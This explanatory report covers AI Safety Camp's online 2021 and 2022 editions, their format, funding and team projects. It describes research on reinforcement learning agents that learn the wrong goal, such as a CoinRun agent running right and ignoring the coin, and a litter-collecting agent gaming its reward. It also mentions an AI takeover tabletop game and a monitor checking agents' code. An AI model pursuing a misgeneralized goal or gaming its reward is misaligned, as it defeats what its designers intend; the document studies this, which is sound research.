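# AI Safety Camp's online editions of 2021 and 2022

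## Why did the camp move online, and how did the 2021 and 2022 editions work?

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a volunteer-founded programme in which small teams of newcomers try a research project on reducing risks from advanced artificial intelligence. It began in 2018 as a residential gathering of about ten days. The fifth edition (January to May 2021) and the sixth (January to June 2022) were entirely online, and participants worked part-time for four to five months.

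Most of the projects belong to alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Several teams worked with reinforcement learning, which trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game, receives a numerical reward based on what it does, and adjusts its behaviour over many attempts to collect more reward. Designers choose the reward to represent what they want, but the match is rarely exact. For example, an agent that earns a point for every piece of litter it picks up may score highest by tipping out the bin and picking the litter up again. Much alignment research concerns mismatches of this kind.

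### The residential camps and the Toronto pivot

Some of the camp's work was remote from the start. Under the founders' project proposal, *AI Safety Research Camp*, researchers would first read one another's ideas remotely and form groups around shared interests. They would then meet for two weeks to turn their exploratory results into first drafts of papers, and advisers would comment on the manuscripts afterwards. In practice the meetings were shorter, about ten days, and at least one followed seven weeks of online study groups.

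According to AI Safety Camp's own statistics, 20 people took part in Gran Canaria in April 2018, 27 near Prague that October and 28 in Madrid in the spring of 2019, at a cost of 547 to 750 euros each. One person at the Prague camp called it "similar to a hackathon for research projects" in feedback that AI Safety Camp collected.

The fourth camp was to be the first in North America. *Apply for AI Safety Camp Toronto 2020!* invited early-career AI researchers and people hoping to switch into the field to come to Toronto in early May 2020. Attendance was free, and a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which had already supported the camp twice, would pay for room and board. Habryka (2019) reported that the grant was $29,000 and that one reason for it was the mostly positive replies he had received from past participants.

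When the pandemic arrived, the organisers kept the dates, 1 to 10 May, and moved the camp to video calls. The Center for Human-Compatible AI also held its annual workshop online for the first time that month, and drew about 150 attendees, up from 90 the year before (CHAI, 2020). AISC's virtual camp, by contrast, had 24 participants in six teams, four fewer people than the Madrid camp.

Moving online did make the camp much cheaper. The organisers had budgeted $40,253 for Toronto and raised $40,014, but with nobody to house or feed they spent only $11,162, leaving $28,852 in the account. Remmelt Ellen, who helped launch the first camp and has coordinated the programme since, later commented on the funding site Manifund that the 2019 and 2020 camps were the two weakest in his opinion. He mentioned the hasty switch to virtual and said that both camps had run on very little money. That describes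 the 2020 camp's spending better than its fundraising, since no earlier edition had raised as much.

### From ten days to four months

The format changed more in 2021 than it had when the camp moved online in 2020. The 2020 camp was still a ten-day event, but the 2021 edition ran from 23 January to 30 May. Teams worked full days online during occasional weekend sprints and did lighter work in between.

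The organisers seem to have left no public explanation from the time for this longer format. The pandemic still made a residential camp impractical in January 2021, and the fifth edition received no new funding, so it spent $10,191 of the Toronto money left over from the fourth. A second ten-day online camp would have been possible under the same constraints, so the organisers must have had another reason for the longer format, perhaps their dissatisfaction with 2020. One can also see the new format as the old preparation phase extended to fill the whole programme, with the residential part removed.

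Arguments that remote work was good in itself came later, and partly from outside the camp. In *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022), the alignment researcher Charlie Steiner, who had interviewed a sample of participants and mentors, listed lower costs and easier logistics as strong advantages of remote group projects. His interviewees tended to think they would prefer the remote version, though they had not tried both. Replying under the post, Ellen thought the virtual edition might suit teams doing machine learning engineering, but that conceptual research might go better at a retreat, where people can talk spontaneously and scribble on flip charts. A part-time schedule also opens the camp to people who cannot leave a job or a degree for ten days, but there is no evidence that this drove the decision in 2021.

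The organisers still hoped to meet in person. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* report (2021) lists an $85,000 grant for "a virtual and physical camp", which the fund paid out in April, halfway through the fifth edition. Ellen recalls that another funder, SFP, gave a further $35,000 that year. The organisers recorded the $85,000 under the 2022 edition and used part of it for a small invitation-only retreat near Prague in October 2022.

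The table sets the three virtual editions side by side, using AI Safety Camp's statistics. The percentages are admissions divided by applications.

| | 2020 (fourth edition) | 2021 (fifth edition) | 2022 (sixth edition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1–10 May | 23 January–30 May | 15 January–5 June |
| Organisers | Colin Bested, Remmelt Ellen, Nix Goldowsky-Dill, JJ Hepburn, Sebastian Kosch, Andrew Player, Cynthia Yoon | Rebecca Baron, Max Chiswick, Remmelt Ellen, Nix Goldowsky-Dill, Richard Möhn | Remmelt Ellen, Sai Joseph, Adam Shimi, Kristi Uustalu |
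| Applicants | 36 | 39 | 229 |
| Interviews | 31 | 28 | 81 |
| Admitted | 32 (89%) | 23 (59%) | 49 (21%) |
| Participants who joined | 24 | 22 | 45 |
| Teams | 6 | 12 (probably 6, see below) | 13 |
| Operating cost per participant | $465 | $463 | $67 |

The 2021 cohort was slightly smaller than the previous one, and the longer format drew only three more applicants than the Toronto camp had. In 2022, applications rose almost sixfold but places only doubled, so the camp went from admitting most applicants to rejecting about four in five.

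The figure of 12 teams for 2021 is probably a mistake. The organisers' published summary of that edition names six teams with 23 members in total. One member, Max Chiswick, was also an organiser, and the other 22 match the number of participants in the statistics, which leaves no participants for another six teams.

The 2022 figure of $67 per person is best read as the cost of running the calls and documents for one more participant, and is a poor measure of what the whole programme cost. It covers only what the organisers call "ops costs", which totalled $3,013, too little to have paid four people for five months. The entries for 2020 and 2021 give only "actual costs" and don't specify whether these include any pay, but the 2021 total of $10,191 would have left little for wages for that edition's five organisers. When an online camp's organisers are paid, their pay is the main expense. For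 the tenth edition, in 2025, Ellen reported spending of $189,000, of which $110,000 went to three organisers' salaries and about $1,000 to software subscriptions.

### A participant's path in 2021

For the fifth edition, the organisers interviewed 28 of the 39 applicants and accepted 23, of whom 22 joined.

Participants did not yet have a project at that point. They discussed ideas with one another, formed teams and settled on a research proposal. Most teams looked for a mentor, an established researcher willing to advise them, only after that. Ellen wrote in his reply to Steiner that the organisers mostly gave teams a list of willing mentors to contact once they had chosen a topic, and that in the editions that worked this way, the organisers matched "at most a few teams per camp" with a fitting mentor. The 2021 results fit his account, with two of the six teams listing a research mentor.

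Ellen attributed the difficulty to a change in participants. Those in the first camp already knew the field well and could submit their own proposals. Later editions admitted people who had spent less time thinking about which problems were worth working on, but still asked them to choose a problem.

The arrangement worked well for participants who arrived with a plan. David Reber intended to use the camp to build a working demonstration of a cautious agent that the researcher Michael Cohen had described in theory. The Long-Term Future Fund granted him $3,273 for the project, and reported that he had a mentor who was excited about the work. Participants who arrived without a topic, a grant or a mentor had to find a topic and a mentor within a few months, while also doing the research.

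The teams then worked remotely between sprints, some with external collaborators, who had joined without going through admission. Each team presented its findings at a final online weekend in May. Some published a paper or post soon afterwards, and most were still working on their projects.

### The 2022 path, and the hours it took

The sixth edition reversed the order and started with the open problems, according to *Applications for AI Safety Camp 2022 Now Open!* (2021), which Adam Shimi posted that November. Mentors such as John Wentworth, Beth Barnes and Stuart Armstrong had proposed the problems and would supervise the work, and applicants picked from a list on the camp's website. Shimi aimed the call at people who had read enough to be convinced that alignment mattered but did not yet trust their own "research taste" to choose a problem. Applicants did not need advanced mathematics.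 Some problems required no particular skills, and others called for unusual ones such as evolutionary genetics or history.

The application form asked open-ended questions, and the organisers interviewed 81 of the 229 applicants. Roughly two thirds were therefore not interviewed, compared with fewer than a third the year before. Those accepted joined a team working on the problem they had applied for. Besides the research, the programme included talks on basic ideas in the field, how alignment research works, and how to find a job or funding. The edition ended with research presentations and some planning of each participant's next steps.

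Shimi's call advertised one hour of work on a normal workday and seven on each day of a weekend sprint. There were 100 weekdays between 15 January and 5 June 2022, so the workday hours alone would total 100. If a team also held one two-day sprint a month for five months, a pace assumed here only for illustration, the sprints would add 70 hours, for a total of 170. Many people probably worked fewer hours, because the five months also included onboarding and the discussions before and after the research.

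Steiner, whose interviews covered earlier editions, estimated that a project took about 100 hours. Ten residential days at eight hours each would come to 80. On these rough numbers, the move to months of part-time work mainly spread out the research time rather than adding to it. A team could wait a week for an experiment to finish or for a mentor to answer an email, which a ten-day camp hardly allows. But participants did most of the work in single hours before or after a day spent on something else.

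Ellen says the organisers reversed the order because they wanted to "serve our mentors better". Steiner, who had no inside knowledge, suspected the reason was that some earlier teams had chosen poor projects and run into trouble. Shimi's description of the intended applicant suggests that Steiner was also partly right.

Oliver Habryka, who assessed the camp for its main funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, had written in an earlier grant round that his biggest concern was the lack of feedback from experienced researchers. For the 2021 grant he surveyed some past participants and talked to alumni who had since done promising work. Several reported large benefits and none reported serious harm. These reports and the scarcity of similar programmes persuaded him to fund the camp again, although as far as he could tell the mentoring had hardly improved. He was judging the earlier camps, since the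 fifth was still under way. The redesign addressed the weakness he had named, though no organiser credits his criticism for the change.

The new order may also help explain the jump in applications. Newcomers could now apply with an interest in one of the listed ideas instead of an idea of their own, and well-known researchers had put their names to the list. But interest in AI safety was also growing at the time, and the application numbers don't show how much each factor contributed.

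Teams that chose a mentor's problem did not have to follow the mentor's approach. While the sixth edition was still running, Ellen estimated that at least half of its teams had ended up exploring angles their mentors had not planned for.

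## What did the 2021 teams find?

All six teams of the fifth edition worked on machine learning, and most of them ran experiments. Four studied which goals reinforcement learning agents pick up in training, how cautiously they explore, how they weigh conflicting objectives, and whether they can share a resource. The other two tried to make neural networks easier to interpret. Two of the six projects led to peer-reviewed papers.

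### Skilled agents with the wrong goal

Jack Koch, James Le and Jacob Pfau, with Lauro Langosco as an external collaborator, wanted to demonstrate a failure that people worried about advanced AI had been discussing since at least 2016. A trained agent moved to unfamiliar surroundings may lose its skills and get stuck or die early, but it may also keep its skills and use them to pursue something its designers never intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of the second failure, now known as goal misgeneralization. They consider it potentially the more dangerous of the two, because an agent that competently pursues a wrong goal can do much more damage than one that blunders.

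Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is right, unlike in the litter example, where the reward was badly chosen. The agent earns plenty of reward in training but little in new surroundings, because it has learned to follow something that accompanied the reward in training and no longer does.

The main experiment used CoinRun, a platform video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward, and ends the level. In the training levels, the coin always sat at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers trained the agent on 100,000 such levels until it reached the coin reliably. They then put the coin at a random reachable spot in each level and let the agent play without further training.

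The agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. In training, going right and getting the coin had always earned the same reward, so the reward didn't favor either, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

The researchers repeated the training with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Doing this in 2% of them (about 2,000 of 100,000) greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. They also calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. Even the agent trained only with coins at the end missed it less often, so it was not ignoring the coin completely. Shah, Varma and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022) replicated the original result and found another way to prevent the failure. An agent trained with coins scattered across the last 20% of each level went on to collect coins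 anywhere.

Three further experiments used mazes:

- An agent trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Widening the area where the cheese could appear during training helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Training had never settled whether colour or shape mattered, so this counts as a mistake only if the designers wanted lines.
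- An agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the keys in the on-screen display of its own inventory.

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone which wrong goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than just going right. To find out, the researchers separately examined its critic, which estimates how much reward to expect from a given position, and its actor, which chooses the moves and learns from the critic's estimates. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then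 built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. Apparently the critic had learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

Some of this work was done after the camp. The first version of the paper came out in May 2021 and used the older term "objective robustness failure". Lee Sharkey, from another camp team, had suggested the set of games and thought of the CoinRun test. David Krueger of the University of Cambridge joined after that version. He proposed a formal definition and the experiment that widened the area where the cheese could appear, and did much of the rewriting. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind tested the definition, and Rohin Shah supplied the new name. The expanded paper appeared in 2022 at ICML, one of the main machine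 learning conferences. Its acknowledgements thank the camp's organisers for bringing the authors together.

An agent's path through its environment could come from pursuing a goal or from a fixed set of reactions. Under the formal definition, the agent has misgeneralized if the path is more probable under the goal explanation and the agent still earns little reward. Orseau tried this on simulated paths across a small grid. Paths that led efficiently to the wrong place had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered. The calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments, so researchers still diagnose misgeneralization in CoinRun by watching what the agent does.

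Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, brought the experiments to a wider audience with a YouTube video titled *We Were Right! Real Inner Misalignment*. The title is fair if "inner misalignment" means only that training produced the wrong goal. But much of the earlier discussion concerned the more specific case of a network that learns to run its own internal search for ways to achieve a goal. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate this kind of search, and an agent could run right in CoinRun without it.

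Later researchers have studied when the failure occurs and how to prevent it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved that ordinary training can produce an agent with the wrong goal when too few levels distinguish that goal from the right one. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the two goals differ in only 1% of training levels. An agent that always follows the wrong goal then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score can produce that agent. The theorem shows only that the failure is possible, so it is compatible with the finding that including 2% of such levels substantially reduced the failure in CoinRun.

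They studied a remedy that keeps choosing the training levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. An agent that ignores the cheese then keeps getting mazes where the cheese is not in the corner. In its ideal form, this method provably prevents the failure. The existing versions that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested did better than ordinary training but sometimes still failed. Designers must also be able to generate the situations that expose the failure and score them correctly, which would be much harder outside a game.

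In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied which wrong goals agents tend to learn, a question the 2021 work had left open. They trained 108 agents to fetch coloured shapes in small mazes, most of them on two different targets in succession, and then offered each agent pairs of objects to choose between. A single score for each object predicted the more popular one in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of what the yellow gem result had suggested. However, the two studies used different objects and training set-ups, and a result from one gem is weak evidence for a general preference.

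### Agents that ask for help

Learning by trial and error is a bad idea when a single mistake is permanent. Jamie Bernardi, David Reber, Magdalena Wache, Peter Barnett and Max Clarke worked on an agent that can instead call on a "mentor", a person or trusted program that temporarily takes control. The underlying theory came from Michael Cohen, who mentored the team at the camp.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) had described an agent that considers many possible models of its world and plans for the worst of the plausible ones. Cohen and Hutter proved that, under an assumption about those models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably never cause an event of a kind that has not happened before. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor it can ask for help, and the chance that it asks falls to zero. But it needs far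 too much computation for anything except very simple environments.

The team built an approximation that needs less computation, based on Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent estimates the total future reward from each action in each situation. To represent uncertainty, their agent keeps a range of estimates for each action and chooses actions using a low quantile of that range. At the 10% quantile, for example, the agent estimates only a 10% chance that the true value is lower.

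Suppose the agent can take a familiar path, which it confidently values at 6, or a shortcut it has hardly tried. It gives the shortcut an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth 0, perhaps because there is a cliff nearby. The shortcut's mean value is 8, so an agent that goes by the mean takes it. Its 10% quantile is 0, so the pessimistic agent stays on the path. If new evidence cuts the chance of the bad case to 5%, the 10% quantile rises to 10, and the pessimistic agent takes the shortcut too.

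A pessimistic agent will not collect that evidence by itself, so it needs the mentor. In Cohen and Hutter's design, the agent also estimates how much reward the mentor would get, and is more likely to hand over control when it expects the mentor to do better than it would. If it expects a reward of 8 from the mentor and a cautious estimate gives 6 for its own best option, it will probably ask the mentor to act. It can then learn from what happens when the mentor takes the shortcut. In a new situation, a pessimistic agent expects little reward from most actions, so it asks often, and it asks less as it becomes more certain.

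The team tested its version on a small grid with cliffs around the edge, where falling off meant zero reward for ever. The agent gradually stopped asking its mentor for help and ended up outperforming it, but the mentor was easy to beat because it moved at random while avoiding the cliffs. The better result is that the agent learned the whole task without ever falling off. However, the proof is for Cohen and Hutter's original agent, and the support for the team's version, which needs less computation, comes from this experiment.

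Some of the team planned to continue with harder tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. Their code repository, *Pessimistic Agents*, lists the grid version as done and a neural-network version for continuous environments as in progress. A faithful implementation of the original agent is on hold.

Other researchers have since pursued the same idea. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) combines it with the other team's subject. Agents trained in CoinRun could ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, and they consistently did better when they asked. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) argues for agents that ask for help on the ground that algorithms that try every possible behaviour cannot guarantee safety in high-stakes settings.

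### Weighing several objectives

Ben Smith, Roland Pihlakas and Robert Klassert started from the view that no single number can capture what people value. An agent with several objectives needs some rule for combining them. If it adds up the scores, a big gain on one objective can outweigh a disaster on another. The maximin rule instead judges each option only by its worst score. With dozens of objectives, almost every action would then look unacceptable, and the agent might do nothing.

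The team looked for a compromise. In the version that worked best, the agent transforms its score x on each objective before adding the results together. The formula in Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, is

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above zero, and f(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ otherwise.

Each additional unit of gain counts for less than the one before, while each additional unit of loss counts for more. If an action gains 3 on one objective and loses 2 on another, plain addition gives +1, so the agent would go ahead. The formula turns the gain into 1.39 and the loss into −6.39, for a total of −5, so the agent refuses. It would accept a loss of 2 only in return for a gain of nearly 600.

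But the answer depends heavily on the units. If we divide both numbers by ten, the action gains 0.3 and loses 0.2, the total becomes slightly positive, and the agent now accepts what is in effect the same trade. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that scale matters a good deal and suggest calibrating each objective first, which they left for later work.

They compared their rule with one that their research mentor, Peter Vamplew, had helped develop, using code he provided. That rule first brings a safety objective up to a fixed threshold and only then pursues the task. One of the tests, BreakableBottles, is a corridor along which the agent has to deliver two bottles. If it carries both at once, it may drop one, which then breaks. The agent earns reward for deliveries and loses some for every step, and a separate safety objective penalises bottles on the floor. UnbreakableBottles is the same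 except that the agent can pick dropped bottles up again. In Doors the agent should close doors behind it, and in Sokoban it should move a box without trapping it in a corner.

The table gives the average overall scores from 100 repetitions. Higher is better.

| Task | Soft maximin, while learning | Threshold rule, while learning | Soft maximin, after learning | Threshold rule, after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
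| BreakableBottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 36.00 | 36.00 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 43.64 | 43.63 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | 43.00 | 43.00 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 | 10.76 | 4.36 | 40.00 |

In BreakableBottles, the agent lost less while learning under the new rule, but its final behaviour was no better. This is probably because an agent under the threshold rule could get stuck early in training. Once it held two bottles, every move that would finish the job also risked a breakage, so it stayed where it was. The new rule always gives some weight to finishing. When the researchers rounded the scores coarsely, which made the rule less sensitive to small changes, its advantage in this task disappeared.

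The paper's abstract states that the new rule reached the same optimal performance after learning. This is true of three tasks, but in Sokoban the new rule did far worse both during and after training. In an earlier workshop paper, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, the two rules were almost level in Sokoban during learning, at 11.06 and 10.91. Such a large change suggests that something in the set-up differed between the versions. The new rule's advantage in BreakableBottles appears in both papers, at 5.57 against 2.55 in the workshop paper.

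The journal paper also compares the rule with an older loss-averse formula that gives almost no credit for large gains. The agents had to maintain supplies of food and drink and could also collect gold. When gold was worth 16 times its basic value, the agent using the new rule spent about 258 of its last 5,000 steps collecting it, compared with 40 for the agent using the older formula, and gave up only a little food and drink. This is good evidence that an agent using the rule can be cautious without ignoring opportunities, at least with three objectives in a tiny world.

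The journal paper came out of the fifth edition, although the organisers' list of outputs places it under the seventh. The team formed in 2021 and presented the workshop version that July, and in the journal paper they thank the camp for giving them a place to meet and begin. After nine months of work, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert wrote in an essay that they were "moderately convinced" that the multi-objective approach deserved more exploration.

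### Reputation, clusters and a simulated game

Quinn Dougherty, Ben Greenberg and Ariel Kwiatkowski studied the tragedy of the commons, in which everyone has a reason to take too much from a shared resource and the resource runs out. An agent that holds back on its own just leaves more for the others. The team gave its agents a public reputation system, hoping they could learn to trust those that harvested sustainably and would all earn more over time. They described this aim in their summary at the end of the edition but reported no result. They released their code and wrote a retrospective, *Mechanisms for Avoiding Tragedy of the Commons in Common Pool Resource Problems*.

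Logan Smith, Viktor Rehnberg, Vlado Baca, Philip Blagoveschensky and Viktor Petukhov, with an external collaborator known as Gurkenglas, tried to divide neural networks into modules that people could study one at a time. They grouped neurons by how often they were active together, how much information they shared, and how similarly they responded to small changes in their inputs. Neurons can form distinct clusters that people still can't interpret, so the team also looked at ways to test whether a cluster was easier to interpret than the same number of other neurons. They ran out of time before they could combine these parts of the work.

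Sharkey's own team, with Daniel Braun, Joe Kwon and Max Chiswick, adapted a technique called feature visualisation to reinforcement learning. The technique gradually adjusts an input, such as an image, until a chosen neuron responds as strongly as possible. This requires calculating how each small change to the input affects the neuron. For a game-playing agent, the calculation must include the game itself, because each action affects what the agent sees next, and ordinary game code does not allow this. The team therefore trained a neural network to imitate the game CoinRun and connected the agent to the imitation. They could then generate whole sequences of play that raised or lowered a chosen neuron's activation.

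The method worked, but the generated scenes were still too blurry. Individual neurons also responded to several unrelated things in different contexts, so the team began looking at combinations of neurons instead. They hoped eventually to use the simulator to remove a chosen behaviour from an agent, but had not tried this when the edition ended.

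## What did the 2022 teams produce?

In 2022 participants worked on mentors' problems that went well beyond machine learning experiments. Teams polled the public about moral disagreement, asked alignment researchers how they work, read up on evolutionary biology and designed a game. At least seven of the 13 teams made some of their work public.

| Subject | Mentor, where known | Public output |
|---|---|---|
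| Moral disagreement | Beth Barnes | Three surveys, workshop paper |
| Language models as research tools | Kyle McDonell, Laria Reynolds | Survey of researchers, dataset, preprint |
| Modularity | John Wentworth | Forum posts |
| Betrayal between agents | – | Workshop paper, code |
| Side effects | – | Forum post |
| Memetics | Daniel Kokotajlo | Three forum posts |
| AI takeover | – | Tabletop game |

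The 2021 edition led to a paper at a major machine learning conference and another in a journal. Everything in this table was published less formally. Both workshop papers appeared at the ML Safety workshop of NeurIPS, another major machine learning conference, but workshops usually accept more preliminary work and review it more lightly. Preprints and forum posts go online without peer review, though forum readers often criticise posts in the comments.

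### Agreeing on how to settle disagreements

People's values conflict, so an AI cannot simply pursue "human values". Marius Hobbhahn and Eric Landgrebe wanted to know whether people who disagree about a moral question might still agree on a way to settle it, such as a vote or a debate. Developers could then align an AI with that procedure instead of with one side's answers. The team hoped this would also make groups less likely to race for control of AI, because each would have less to fear from another group's AI.

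In *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes (2022) surveyed about 1,000 people in the United States who did small paid jobs online. The sample was not nationally representative.

Respondents first gave their views on eight moral questions and disagreed as much as one would expect. For example, about 20% strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral and about 45% strongly disagreed. Their views also seemed firm. Most of those who did not consider early abortion immoral said that strong scientific evidence that the fetus is conscious would not change their minds. More than 80% thought they were unlikely to change their minds on a moral belief in the next ten years.

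The main part of the survey offered seven endings to a sentence that began "A good social policy". It might come from elected representatives, from world-class experts, from a debate between well-intentioned experts who disagree, or from thinking about the issue for a very long time. It might also be the policy that maximises happiness, that most people consent to, or that the respondent's friends and family agree with. Respondents said how far they agreed with each ending in four scenarios:

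- No particular setting.
- A "good future society", in which everyone is much smarter than anyone today, considers all perspectives and wants the best solution.
- The same society, but the procedure reaches the opposite of the respondent's own view.
- The same society, and the procedure reaches the opposite of the respondent's view on abortion.

Average agreement rose in the good future society, fell when the result went against the respondent, and fell further when the subject was abortion. Even then, the average was still on the side of agreement for six of the seven endings, all except friends and family.

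Hobbhahn and Landgrebe call this mild evidence that people's support for such procedures is robust, and a stronger claim would be hard to justify. They point out that survey respondents tend to agree with any statement they are given. Respondents also expected the procedures to arrive at something close to their own views, and those who expected this most tended to agree more, though the correlations were all below 0.5. The wording probably raised agreement too, since few people object to a policy that maximises happiness. Happiness and consent are also standards for judging policies rather than procedures for choosing them.

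A bigger problem is that stated approval may not show whether people would accept a real ruling. Someone who accepts an imaginary ruling against their view on abortion gives up nothing, but they might have to give up a great deal under a real one. An average is also a poor guide to the people with the strongest views. A few well-resourced groups that refused to accept the procedure could start the race that the team wanted to prevent.

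Hobbhahn and Landgrebe then tried to overturn their own result in a follow-up survey (2022). Reversing the order of the answers, or asking how good the result would be instead of whether people agreed, made little difference. Agreement fell when the decision-makers had different moral or political views from the respondent, and when the question included a reminder that people have flaws. It fell a lot when benevolent AIs replaced the benevolent humans of the good future society. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe suggest that people will give power to a procedure as long as humans control it. The human and AI versions of this question went to different samples, which may account for a little of the gap.

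Because its proposal was about aligning AI, the team then asked about AI more directly. For the last post in the *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* series, published in March 2023, it polled another 1,000 people about three imagined systems: a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot worker. Respondents rated five ways of choosing each system's instructions. The team needed five trial versions before people's examples of what such an AI could do showed that they had understood the description.

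Survey respondents gave the lowest ratings to letting the company choose, for all three systems. They rated following the users' values well, except when the system was advising a government. The best-rated instruction overall told the AI to think through many possible outcomes and take the action it believed best for society. But the wording of this option includes a good result, and "whatever the company wants" sounds bad even without much thought. The survey is better evidence that Americans dislike unchecked corporate control than that they would trust an AI to work out what is good for them.

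### Tools for alignment researchers

Jan Kirchner, Jacques Thibodeau and Logan Smith, who had been on the 2021 team that clustered neurons, wanted to use language models to speed up alignment research. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, they published *A survey of tool use and workflows in alignment research*, for which they asked established and prospective researchers how they worked and which tools would help. The team compared its plan to Elicit, a research assistant from Ought, but wanted tools made for alignment research that kept a person more closely involved.

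*Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment research* followed in December. In it, the team explained that they wanted to learn what was useful before much more powerful models existed, so that researchers could immediately use the last generation before the most dangerous one for alignment work. Ideally, alignment researchers would get most of the benefit from the tools for the first six months. A tool that helps people read papers and develop ideas would also help them make AI more powerful, so the plan depended on this head start, which is difficult to keep once a tool is public.

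The team also collected alignment research from many sources, including articles never published in a journal. It analysed the collection to find the main research directions, who was prominent in each, and where they published. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, the forum summary of this work, describes a fast-growing field with several subfields developing in parallel. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) cites the full preprint, *Researching Alignment Research*.

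The most practical result was a classifier, a program trained on the collected articles to recognise alignment research. It found relevant articles that the team had missed, so it could help keep the collection up to date. Because it was trained on existing work, it will be best at finding similar articles and may well miss a new idea in unfamiliar vocabulary. The map is also limited by its sources, since the choice of sources partly determines which subfields appear.

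The project attracted some attention while the camp was still running. Jan Leike, who was leading alignment work at OpenAI, mentioned it in an essay proposing that the field first build an AI good enough to help with alignment research. A related approach became known as cyborgism after a 2023 essay of that name. A "cyborg" is a researcher who works closely with a language model, for example by generating many continuations of a text, choosing the most promising and steering from there, while supplying the goals and judgement throughout. The essay's pseudonymous co-author janus had worked with the 2022 team, and the camp's organisers say that most founders of the cyborgism community had attended the camp or done related projects before. Crediting the camp with the idea would overstate its role, because some of these people were already experimenting with language models when they arrived.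 The 2023 edition had its own cyborgism team.

AI agents can now do much of the work that the 2022 team wanted to assist. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), four agents first write a survey of the relevant literature. Five more, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then spend up to 48 hours reading it, proposing methods for fixing an alignment failure, writing the code and training a model. A monitor must approve the code, and a separate evaluator scores the results. This set-up involves far less human steering than the cyborg approach, in which a person steers the model constantly. But it needs a benchmark to improve on, and much of the work the 2022 team collected was conceptual and has none.

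### Why would a network become modular?

The 2021 clustering team had looked for modules in existing neural networks. Lucius Bushnaq, Avery Griffin and Callum McDougall asked what would make training produce modules. Knowing this might help researchers predict which parts of a network could be studied separately, or train networks that are easier to divide into such parts.

The question belonged to John Wentworth's search for "selection theorems". A selection theorem would state what kinds of system a process such as evolution or machine learning tends to produce in a given environment. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, an overview of the field, estimated that about two full-time researchers were working on the agenda, so three part-time newcomers were a noticeable addition.

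Evolution has produced bodies with fairly separate organs, but trained neural networks are usually much more tangled. One explanation is that organisms face changing goals whose parts stay the same. The classic evidence comes from simulations that the biologists Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon published in 2005. They evolved small electronic circuits through many rounds of random mutation and selection. In one task, a circuit received four signals, X, Y, Z and W, each either on or off, and had to calculate

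(X differs from Y) AND (Z differs from W).

With this goal fixed, evolution found circuits that gave the right answers but had no clear parts. Kashtan and Alon then switched the goal every 20 generations between this one and

(X differs from Y) OR (Z differs from W).

Modular circuits evolved when the goal switched back and forth between two goals with parts in common. One part of the circuit compared X and Y, another compared Z and W, and a third combined the two answers. Both goals need the same two comparisons, so a modular circuit can adapt by changing only the third part. A tangled circuit may need changes throughout, and by the time it has adapted, the goal has switched again. Switching between goals with no parts in common did not produce modules.

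The team's review, *Theories of Modularity in the Biological Literature*, also covers rival explanations. Perhaps the best known is that connections such as nerve fibres take material to build and energy to run, so evolution removes those that aren't useful enough, starting with the long ones between distant parts. In simulations published in 2013, Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson found that penalizing networks for their connections made them modular even when the goal never changed.

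These explanations lead to different advice for anyone training a neural network. If changing goals are the cause, one should vary the task in a structured way, whereas a penalty on connections should be enough if the cause is the cost of connections. It is also unclear how well either result carries over from evolution, which tries random changes and keeps the ones that work, to ordinary training, which calculates small improvements to all the connections at once. Ordinary training may have less trouble with a tangled network because it can coordinate changes across the whole of it.

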